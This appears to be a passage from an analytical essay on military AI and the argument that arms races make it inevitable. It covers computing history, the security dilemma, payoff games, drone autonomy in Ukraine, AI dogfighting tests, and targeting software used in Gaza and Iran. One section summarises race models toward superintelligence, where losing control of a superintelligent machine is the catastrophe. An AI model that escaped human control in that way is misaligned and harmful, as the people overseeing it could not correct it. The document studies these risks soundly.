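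DARPA cancelled the vehicle, mainly because nobody could write vision software that reliably turned camera data into a picture of the ground ahead. It also cancelled the Pilot's Associate, after getting some useful components from it. But the Navy got two working planning programs, speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and the DART program helped schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. A former director of the agency claimed that DART alone repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but it is significant that he chose a logistics program rather than a weapon as his example.

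Roland and Shiman conclude that "the program went where the technology allowed it to go". DARPA commissioned their book, which gave them more access than most historians have, but withdrew its support before they had finished, which left them with less reason than most official historians to flatter their subject. Their conclusion counts against the view that a determined military can have whatever it will pay for. But it offers opponents of autonomous weapons only limited reassurance, because software that failed in 1990 may succeed later, and software now steers both cars and missiles.

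Rivalry helped the programme win funding, but Congress overestimated the rival. It paid for the programme partly out of fear of Japan, an American ally whose Fifth Generation computer project was a commercial threat. The Japanese project never overtook American computing, and some of the American programme's own supporters later said that Japan had been on the wrong track from the start.

The three military applications did not follow from the technology either. Robert Kahn, the computer scientist who conceived the programme, wanted to fund the underlying research and see what it made possible. His director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the armed services would only buy products, so he insisted on putting the applications at the centre of the programme.

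### Civilian computers and military failures

Germany had as much reason as Britain or the United States to want faster calculation during the war. In Berlin in 1941, the engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a programmable computer that used telephone relays, and an aviation research institute paid part of the cost. But when his colleague Helmut Schreyer asked for money to build a much faster electronic successor, the authorities turned him down because they did not think it would matter to the war, though Germany's enemies were about to use electronic computers against it.

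Businesses had been processing data by machine long before this. Herman Hollerith built punched-card machines for the 1890 US census, and insurers and railways were using such machines routinely by the 1930s. Scientists at Los Alamos were able to design the first atomic bombs without an electronic computer, using the same kind of punched-card machines and desk calculators.

The first computer to do routine office work was LEO, which J. Lyons and Company, the owner of a chain of British tea shops, built for its own use. In November 1951, Lyons began using it to calculate the value of its bakeries' output. The armed forces had not asked for LEO. However, Lyons based it on EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge whose designer, Maurice Wilkes, had attended lectures in Philadelphia in 1946 by the builders of the US Army's ENIAC. So although LEO is good evidence that businesses wanted computers by 1951,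 it is poor evidence that they could have had them by then without the US Army.

Soviet computing had strong military backing and still fell behind. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a working computer by 1951, and ten years later a Soviet computer guided an interceptor to a ballistic missile warhead in a test. But by the end of the 1960s the government had decided to copy IBM's System/360, and Soviet industry trailed the American one from then on. Secrecy kept military advances from civilian engineers, factories made poor components, and ministries built machines that could not run each other's programs. Central planning caused much of this, so military control alone is not to blame. The comparison does suggest that American military orders worked as well as they did because private companies were ready to take over as buyers. In the table of chip sales, private purchases rise from nothing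 to $197 million in six years, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent.

### Did these systems have to exist?

In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards disputes the usual account that the armed forces adopted digital computers because they best met an existing need. In the late 1940s digital machines were huge and unreliable, while analog control devices had worked well in the war. Many Air Force leaders also thought air defence was a waste of money and preferred to rely on their bombers. Jay Forrester's group at MIT needed a sponsor, so it worked out military uses for digital computers and presented them to officers, whose interest then changed what the group built. Edwards calls this "mutual orientation". He thinks the SAGE air defence system also met a political wish, after the Soviet atomic test, to believe that technology could seal the country off from attack.

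Edwards doubts that SAGE would have worked in a real war, while the National Research Council calls it a technical success. Both may be right, since computers can run as designed even when the defence they are part of fails. But if Edwards is right, military usefulness cannot explain why the United States built SAGE.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made a similar argument about nuclear missile guidance in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He interviewed the engineers and found that each gain in accuracy had taken years of expensive work, which organisations paid for only when they wanted it. Many people had assumed that missiles grew more accurate because technology naturally improves. The Air Force needed great accuracy because it wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, to threaten cities, which required much less. Airlines used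 related guidance devices to cross oceans, and once these were accurate enough to bring an aircraft to its destination, the airlines preferred to spend their money on making them more reliable and cheaper. MacKenzie argued that a technical trend continues partly because people expect it to and invest accordingly.

A good objection to both writers is that the Soviet Union had very different institutions, yet it also built computers for missile defence and made its long-range missiles more accurate. If rivals with such different politics end up with similar weapons, perhaps politics determines only the date and the details. MacKenzie could reply that the weapons were less alike than they look, because Soviet designers long made up for poor accuracy with bigger warheads. MacKenzie could also point out that the two countries watched and imitated each other, so they are not independent experiments.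 But this second point helps MacKenzie less than it seems to, because states copying each other's weapons is just what we would expect if the inevitability argument were right.

The hydrogen bomb shows how hard it is to separate choice from pressure. ENIAC helped physicists study the bomb, but having the computer did not commit anyone to building it. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build it. President Truman went ahead three months later, in large part because of the Soviet atomic test. He had a real choice, but rivalry pushed him strongly towards building it. The history of computing cannot show whether an agreement with Moscow could have removed that pressure.

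The precedent supports the prediction that armed forces will use a general-purpose technology such as AI for something, and that their money will speed up the parts they care about. It is much less useful for predicting particular weapons. Someone in 1945 could have correctly foreseen that armies would use computers without being able to deduce SAGE. Trusting DARPA's plans in 1983 would have led someone to expect the robot vehicle and not the logistics program.

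SAGE also left important decisions to people, as the "semi-automatic" in its name suggests. Operators identified the aircraft on their screens and decided which to intercept, while the computer tracked them and calculated interception courses. People made these decisions partly because 1950s computers could not reliably tell a bomber from an off-course airliner. Later warning computers gave false alarms that people had to recognise as false. Today's software is much better at identifying objects, so a government that wants a person to make the decision can no longer rely on technical limitations to ensure that one does.

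## Why would rival states build weapons that none of them wants?

Two governments can both want peace and still arm against each other. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this happens because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, a British navy strong enough to protect Britain's imports could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies. Other states then arm in response, and this is the security dilemma. Good intentions don't remove it, because no leader can guarantee how the next one will behave, and no world government exists to enforce such a promise.

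Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo in which W. G. Nicholson reasons this way about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Either Britain or Russia might build it. Nicholson thought that Britain would gain if it built alone and would be much worse off if Russia did. If both built, Britain would have wasted its money but would be no less safe than before. He therefore favoured building. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

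The political scientist Charles Glaser argued that making a rival less secure can be worthwhile, since it may deter that rival. Paul Scharre takes up this point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. But it does harm when the rival responds and both sides end up with the same balance of power and less money, or with a worse kind of war. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of what France was doing. Neither army gained much from it, and soldiers on both sides suffered.

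### When attack and defence look alike

The dilemma is worse when other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state then cannot protect itself without seeming to threaten its neighbours. It is also worse when attack has the advantage, by which Jervis means that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own.

An advantage for attack can lead to both arms races and war. If it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, rivals will keep trying to outbuild each other. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis can quickly turn into a war. In 1914 most European leaders believed that a fast offensive would win, so each side had a reason to move before the other. They learned only once the war had begun that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders.

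Military AI largely meets the first condition. The same image-recognition software can help an army find an invader's tanks or find targets for an invasion of its own. Fashion software and missiles can also use the same methods, but The Next Web (2019) exaggerated when it claimed that the technology behind the Chinese company Alibaba's fashion software could just as easily guide missiles, because a missile needs data and tests that a clothes shop does not. A rival's AI is also harder to count than its planes or missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win a war, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Scharre similarly told Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that fighting may be the only sure way to find out whose drone-swarm software is better.

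A state can still judge partly from the hardware how threatening a neighbour's weapons are. A gun that shoots down rockets close to a ship cannot be used to invade another country, whatever its software does, so it is much more reassuring than a long-range armed drone.

It is less clear that AI gives attack the advantage. Scharre said that drones seem to have made the front lines in Ukraine more static, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. In Jervis's sense, this is closer to a success for defence, since a weaker country was keeping a stronger navy at a distance.

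The effect could be very different for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make a surprise attack on its nuclear forces more tempting. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this. Even if he is right, a government that doubts the countermeasures will work might be quick to attack in a crisis, much as governments were in 1914.

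The speed of machine decisions creates a related pressure. In 2016 Robert Work asked what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines make decisions faster than people, even if they make bad ones. Scharre compares this with stock markets, where trading programs that react in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but nobody can halt a war in the same way.

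A state also fears falling behind less if it could withstand the losses that might follow. Jervis uses the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A large country today could probably survive a few years with worse drones than its rival, but a small country with a hostile neighbour might not. The argument from rivalry is therefore stronger for some states than for others.

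### A game with invented numbers

A simple game shows how much room these pressures leave for restraint. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
| **A builds** | 3.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 3.5 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say rivalry makes military AI inevitable.

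Now suppose the weapons sometimes fire on their own side or start fights that nobody ordered, and these accidents lower each builder's payoff by *c*. A lone builder now gets 3.5 − *c*, and if both build, they get 2 − *c* each.

| Accident cost | Better choice if the rival refrains | Better choice if the rival builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Refrain | Build | Stag hunt |
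| Above 1 | Refrain | Refrain | Restraint, whatever the rival does |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each prefers the stag and will wait for it if he trusts the rest. In the stag hunt between A and B, each state refrains if it thinks the other will refrain with a probability higher than 2(1 − *c*). The states need less trust in each other when the weapons are more dangerous to their owners, so the required probability falls from 80 percent when *c* is 0.6 to 20 percent when *c* is 0.9.

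Ordinary accidents may do too little harm to deter a state from building these weapons. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that the armed forces treat such losses as part of the job. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development and killed 30 people, but the Pentagon continued the program. *c* also includes only the harm that the builder itself suffers. If a drone kills farmers in a foreign country by mistake, its owner may suffer very little. An accident that starts an unwanted war with a major power would make *c* much larger.

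Inspection can make restraint possible even if accidents do no harm. Suppose *c* is 0 again, and a state that secretly builds has a probability *d* of being caught before the weapons give it any advantage. If it is caught, its rival builds too, and the cheat gets 2 instead of 3.5. Cheating is then worth 3.5 − 1.5*d* on average. If *d* is more than one third, this is less than the 3 the state would get by keeping the agreement, so inspectors could miss more than half of all cheating and still deter it. Premise 4 of the inevitability argument, that states cannot verify a ban on software, therefore has to mean that they cannot detect even a third of cheating, or cannot detect it in time.

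Inspectors need to catch fewer cheats when accidents make building less attractive. With *c* at 0.25, one in six is enough. But they need to catch more if the reward for cheating is larger. If a lone builder got 5 instead of 3.5, and *c* were again zero, inspectors would have to catch two in three. Even good inspection doesn't guarantee an agreement, because a state that expects its rival to build will still want to build.

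The game also assumes that each state chooses once. Jervis argues that if rivals face the same choice repeatedly, a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt, since a state that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. Repetition deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate after the first round.

### Races to superintelligence

Much of the recent theory about AI races concerns superintelligence, the kind of AI that I. J. Good expected to surpass people and take over. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a foundational model of such a race in 2016. In the model, competing teams choose how careful to be, and being careful slows them down. The first team to finish wins, but the less careful it was, the more likely a disaster is.

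Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that two results of this model matter for rivalry between states. Safety can fall when there are more competitors, and also when competitors know more about each other's progress. With more competitors, somebody is more likely to be close behind. Knowledge matters because a team that can see a rival just ahead knows that skipping some safety precautions might win the race, whereas a team that knows nothing about its rivals can't tell whether skipping them would make any difference.

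This can be consistent with the result about inspection because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. Restraint is safer when inspectors report that a rival is keeping an agreement, but a spy's report that the rival is three months from finishing may make restraint more dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two states might stop racing out of pure self-interest. In their model, each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes every precaution. A safe victory is worth 1. A catastrophe harms both states by an amount *C*. Unlike in the earlier model, *C* can be greater than 1, because losing control of a superintelligent machine could be worse than losing to a rival.

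If one state pauses, the other also prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1, with *B* = (1 − *s*) / *σ*.

Here *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *L* is the state's chance of losing if both pause, and *s* (0.85) is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. Technological uncertainty is *σ*, and a higher value makes racing less likely to change who wins.

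For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with *σ* at 0.1, the threshold for *C* is about 1.6. Both race below that threshold, but above it they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, and can settle on a mutual pause. By a similar formula, each would pause even if the other raced once *C* reached about 8.9. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Unequal rivals can also end up in a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races to catch up.

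These results show that racing is not automatically in a state's interest, but they have less bearing on a moratorium than the paper's title suggests. In the formulas, one state always wins, even if both pause, so a mutual pause is closer to a slow and careful race than to a ban. For the same reason, *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins, although Roussel and colleagues present it as measuring whether superintelligence is possible at all. The 15 percent risk is their own estimate, based on surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

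Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. Their evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. But according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), President Trump has since dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. Researchers and voters may be growing more concerned, but that does not mean the governments in the race are becoming more cautious.

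Only some of this applies to battlefield weapons. Armies, like laboratories, can save time by skipping tests, and the result about the number of competitors probably matters even more for them. Roussel and colleagues assume two players because few countries have the computers and experts to build superintelligence, whereas many more countries can build drones.

The argument that catastrophe makes restraint worthwhile applies less well to drones. A faulty drone can kill the wrong people, but it is very unlikely to destroy the country that built it, so *C* is much lower. However, the winner's advantage is also smaller, because a rival who is behind this year can copy the leader's design and catch up. This makes restraint easier.

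Nuclear command is the main exception, because each automated launch system would add its own risk of starting a war by mistake. If that risk is large enough, a state would be safer not automating even if its rival did. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that weaker states that are losing ground might still find automation attractive, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

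### Is there an arms race?

Scharre argues that states are not in an AI arms race. He uses a definition that Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races, published in 1979. In an arms race, two or more states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure from each other and not for domestic reasons. Military spending had historically grown by an average of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Wallace thought that in an arms race it would grow by more than 10 percent a year and might reach 20 or 25.

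The United States and China are comparable rivals, but Scharre argues that their spending on military AI is far too low for a race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre told Rodriguez that although senior officials call AI their first priority, their budgets suggest that the F-35 fighter is.

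Scharre thinks the United States and China are competing to adopt AI. American AI companies may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he estimates that the US military is at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the best civilian AI. A lead of a few months in developing AI gives a military little advantage if it will take years to put that AI to use.

His spending figures are weaker evidence than they look. Wallace's test measures how fast spending grows, while 0.7 percent is one year's share of the budget. A race in something as cheap as software might also not be visible in total military spending. If the Pentagon had increased its AI spending from $5 billion to $25 billion in one year, its whole budget of about $700 billion would have grown by less than 3 percent. The definition works well for battleships, which cost so much that any race to build them would visibly affect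 the budget.

Other objections concern which spending to count. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, estimated that China was probably spending far less on military AI than people had assumed. The Next Web replied that it didn't matter which budget the money came from, because armed forces can use civilian discoveries. Scharre accepts that private companies do most of the spending on AI, but points out that most of this spending has nothing to do with weapons. He thinks a technology race may well exist, and that counting all the spending would show that kind of race rather than an arms race.

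Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) say in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that arms-race dynamics are already visible. They cite the exchange of military knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the spread of battle-tested AI. This is better evidence about behaviour than a budget from 2020, and it suggests that small wars can speed up competition between large powers. But states have long copied weapons that worked in other countries' wars, which they can do without an arms race in Wallace's sense.

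Scharre allows for a looser meaning of "arms race". Biologists use the term when predators and prey keep evolving in response to each other, and he thinks armies could get into a similar race to make decisions faster. He also told TIME that a lack of national or international coordination could lead to a dangerous arms race. He and his critics disagree less about the danger than about whether "arms race" describes the present. The term matters because politicians use it to argue for moving faster.

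### How a false belief can start a race

In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had very few such missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s. The US Air Force had wanted the missiles anyway, and Kennedy continued the build-up after he knew the truth, but the false belief made a large programme easier to justify. Soviet leaders then had a real American lead to worry about.

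The belief that China was far ahead in military AI spending had a similar weakness. MIT Technology Review reported that China seemed to spend most of its AI money on civilian research, according to CSET's estimates, while the United States planned to spend most of its 2020 federal AI budget on defence. The United States may therefore have been outspending China on military AI while American commentators warned that it was losing. The estimates were uncertain and do not show how the two countries compare in 2026.

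Public claims about an "AI arms race" often aren't about weapons. In a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, Andrew Yang said that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China. His evidence, according to *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019), was China's access to data and its investment in research. Pascal and Hwang argued for a mixture of competition and cooperation instead. Scharre, writing in Foreign Affairs (2019), thought the belief in a race was itself the main danger, because it would make every country hurry to deploy unsafe systems.

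Whether such a belief can start a race depends on which game the states are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state builds whatever it believes about its rival, though a false report that the rival is building might lead it to build more. In the stag hunt, with *c* at 0.75, a state refrains as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. A convincing report that the rival is building leads the state to build, which gives the rival a good reason to build as well. The claim that talk of a race could cause one therefore assumes that states would hold back if they trusted each other, which many believers in inevitability deny.

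Abiri, a law professor, argues that companies and politicians also use the belief in a race with China to resist safety rules. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that the United States would lose the race without it, but the ban did not pass. Abiri thinks giving up regulation brings very little advantage, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

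Lobbyists did not invent the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. But this was a company's plan, not the government's, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They contrast this with the United States, where a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 and President Trump declares that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese leaders who take such statements seriously could decide that they have to race too.

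Mistakes about a rival's military AI may also last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. American satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites, which were large and hard to hide. A drone's software isn't visible in a photograph, so a government that wrongly believes its rival is ahead may have no comparable way to find out.

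## How far have states gone in building AI for combat?

Navies have used weapons that select and attack targets by themselves since the 1980s, but only against a few kinds of target. In the wars of 2025 and 2026, most of the AI that armed forces used either proposed targets for a person to approve or steered a drone through its last few hundred metres to a target that a person had picked. Some drones may also be able to search for vehicles or people and attack them without a human decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported in November 2026 that, according to activists, such drones have struck in a few places but nobody has deployed them widely. The claim that they are not widespread is more credible because activists who want a ban have no reason to understate the danger.

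### Old weapons that choose their own targets

The US Navy began putting Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. A missile flying just above the waves at the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about six seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to recognise it and aim. In automatic mode, the gun therefore operates by itself. Its radar searches the sky, a computer works out from an object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does.

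Aegis, the system that runs the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, can also fire automatically, at much longer range. The crew decides beforehand which speeds, heights and directions count as a threat. Engineers wrote the rules for both systems by hand, and neither needs what people now call AI.

Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, operates with less human control. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there for hours, compares the radar signals it receives with a list in its memory, and dives onto the source of one that matches. Nobody approves the attack on that particular radar, so Harpy is a fully autonomous weapon.

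Armed forces could accept these systems because the weapons attack only certain kinds of target within a limited area. Phalanx fires at fast objects approaching a ship, and Harpy attacks sources of radar signals, so neither has to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Phalanx has a range of only a few kilometres, usually over open sea, and its crew can switch it off. Harpy flies beyond its crew's control, but it searches only the area they chose, and only until its fuel runs out. These limits don't prevent every mistake. Harpy can't detect that a radar is next to a hospital, and Patriot missile batteries, which also have an automatic mode, shot down friendly jets in 2003.

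### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The link tends to fail just before the drone hits. As the drone descends towards a tank, hills and buildings block the signal, and a Russian jammer near the tank drowns out the remaining signal. The video breaks up and the pilot can no longer steer, so the drone may miss even if it was on course two seconds earlier.

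Terminal guidance covers those last seconds. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes it in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot finds a vehicle while the link still works and marks it on the screen. Onboard software then looks for the same shape in each new camera image and steers the drone to keep that shape in the centre. If the link fails, the software keeps steering until impact. Terminal guidance is useful even without jamming. For example, the Ukrainian Hornet attack drone communicates through Starlink satellites, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from them.

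Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in March 2025 that onboard guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones could then do what had taken eight or nine. Nobody has published a controlled test, and the people who supply such figures often make or fly the drones. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian developer says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets. The two figures may measure different things, because following a truck that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding one.

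Few Ukrainian drones used AI at first. Bondar counted about 10,000 drones with AI among the nearly two million that Ukraine produced in 2024. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits, equal to less than 1 percent of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, though other companies sold similar kits. In August 2026 Zhluktenko said that many Ukrainian drones had target lock.

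Some drones now seem to find targets too. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays a BBC account from Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes. He says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian targets as they find them. This sounds like an autonomous weapon, but Zhluktenko says that every system now deployed keeps a significant human role, especially in choosing the target. Both men could be right if an operator watches through Starlink and confirms what the software has found. There are no public figures on how often operators do this, or on what happens when the satellite link fails before they can.

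Not all Ukrainian manufacturers keep a person in the loop for every attack. Irina Terekh, who runs the missile and drone maker Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company uses both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, although she thinks a person should make the final decision. Another expert in the article warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could malfunction and threaten friendly troops or civilians. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman adds that the software only compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

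Armies can also defeat jamming without terminal guidance. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jammers do not affect the fibre, so the pilot gets a clear picture until the drone hits. The spool is heavy, the fibre can snag on trees, and few such drones can fly more than a few tens of kilometres. Military pressure has therefore produced one solution that gives the machine more to do and another that, within that range, keeps a person in control to the end.

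### How an AI pilot learns to fight

Engineers train most AI fighter pilots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In a simulator with two jets, a neural network receives numbers such as its own speed and height and the direction of its opponent, and moves the stick and throttle many times a second. At first its movements are random, and the jet crashes. The engineers award points for getting behind the opponent with the gun on target, and deduct points for being hit or flying into the ground. After each batch of fights, an algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that led to more points become more likely. The network can also fight earlier copies of itself, so its opponents get better as it improves. Simulated fights run faster than real ones and on many computers at once, so a network can crash millions of times without destroying a real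 aircraft.

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a simulated dogfighting contest called the AlphaDogfight trials. A program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat those of seven other teams and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It had advantages that it would not have had in the air. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor can do. The program also relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which air forces forbid in training because the two aircraft might collide.

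A network trained this way may fail in a real aircraft because no simulator is exact. For example, it may have learned a turn that works only because the simulator gets the drag slightly wrong. Engineers can reduce this problem by changing the simulated jet's weight, drag and sensor delays from one fight to the next, so the network cannot depend on any one value. They then fly the real aircraft within strict limits on height and distance, compare its behaviour with the simulator's prediction, and correct the software.

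DARPA and the US Air Force have tested AI programs as pilots of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carried safety pilots who could take over. The programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the aircraft needed to fly safely. The Air Force did not say which aircraft won, but the result is of limited importance because modern fighters mostly shoot at each other from far beyond visual range.

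Later tests moved towards that kind of fighting. In May and June 2025 the German company Helsing flew its AI on a Swedish Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot on board to fire. The US Air Force's two prototype combat drones, which it wants to fly beside crewed fighters, made their first flights in August and October that year. In November the Turkish company Baykar announced that its jet-powered drone, the Kızılelma, had shot down a target aircraft with a radar-guided missile in a planned test. Baykar's account shows that the drone can fire at another aircraft, but not that software made the decision to fire.

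### Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems have played a much larger part in war than AI pilots. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said that it had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

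The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because they agree on many points, but the officers spoke anonymously and no outsider has audited the system. Even by their accounts, Lavender did not launch attacks; people approved them, though the approval was close to a formality.

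The United States used a larger system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as software for sorting drone video. The system combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and the positions of American forces on one map. It proposes targets and ways of attacking them, and a commander chooses. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) says users can ask it questions in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude provided this function, although the Pentagon was looking for a replacement after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Maven is several years older than Claude, so NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* exaggerates when it claims that Palantir built Maven on top of Claude.

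The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI did work in seconds that had previously taken hours or days. Brennan also reports that AI sped up warnings to aircrews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that warnings of Iranian threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds.

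It is hard to tell how much of the campaign's speed came from Maven, because most of the claims come from people who command the forces or sell the software. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas in this war one person had planned twice as many in two weeks. Those figures would make each planner more than a thousand times as productive as in 2003, so they are probably not careful measurements.

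On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Livingstone reported that, according to UN and Iranian officials, at least 168 people died. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. The school is less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's study of satellite images found that it was inside the base until a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. At the end of November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings, so nobody outside it can tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target. A map ten years out of date could have misled a planner working without a computer, though a planner with fewer targets to check might have had time to notice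 the error.

Years of use have not shown whether Maven saves civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that American forces introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, eight months after the Pentagon started the project. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, its software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander ordered an attack. The survivor said that he lost an arm and that two other farm workers were killed, but the American military rejected his claim. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and reports that harm rose. But the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017, so the software may not have caused the rise.

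Speed did not win the war against Iran either. By July, Cooper reported that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory. This counts against the claim that a state without such software must lose, though a rival's generals may still buy it after seeing the first 24 hours.

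### What the Pentagon ordered and what it got

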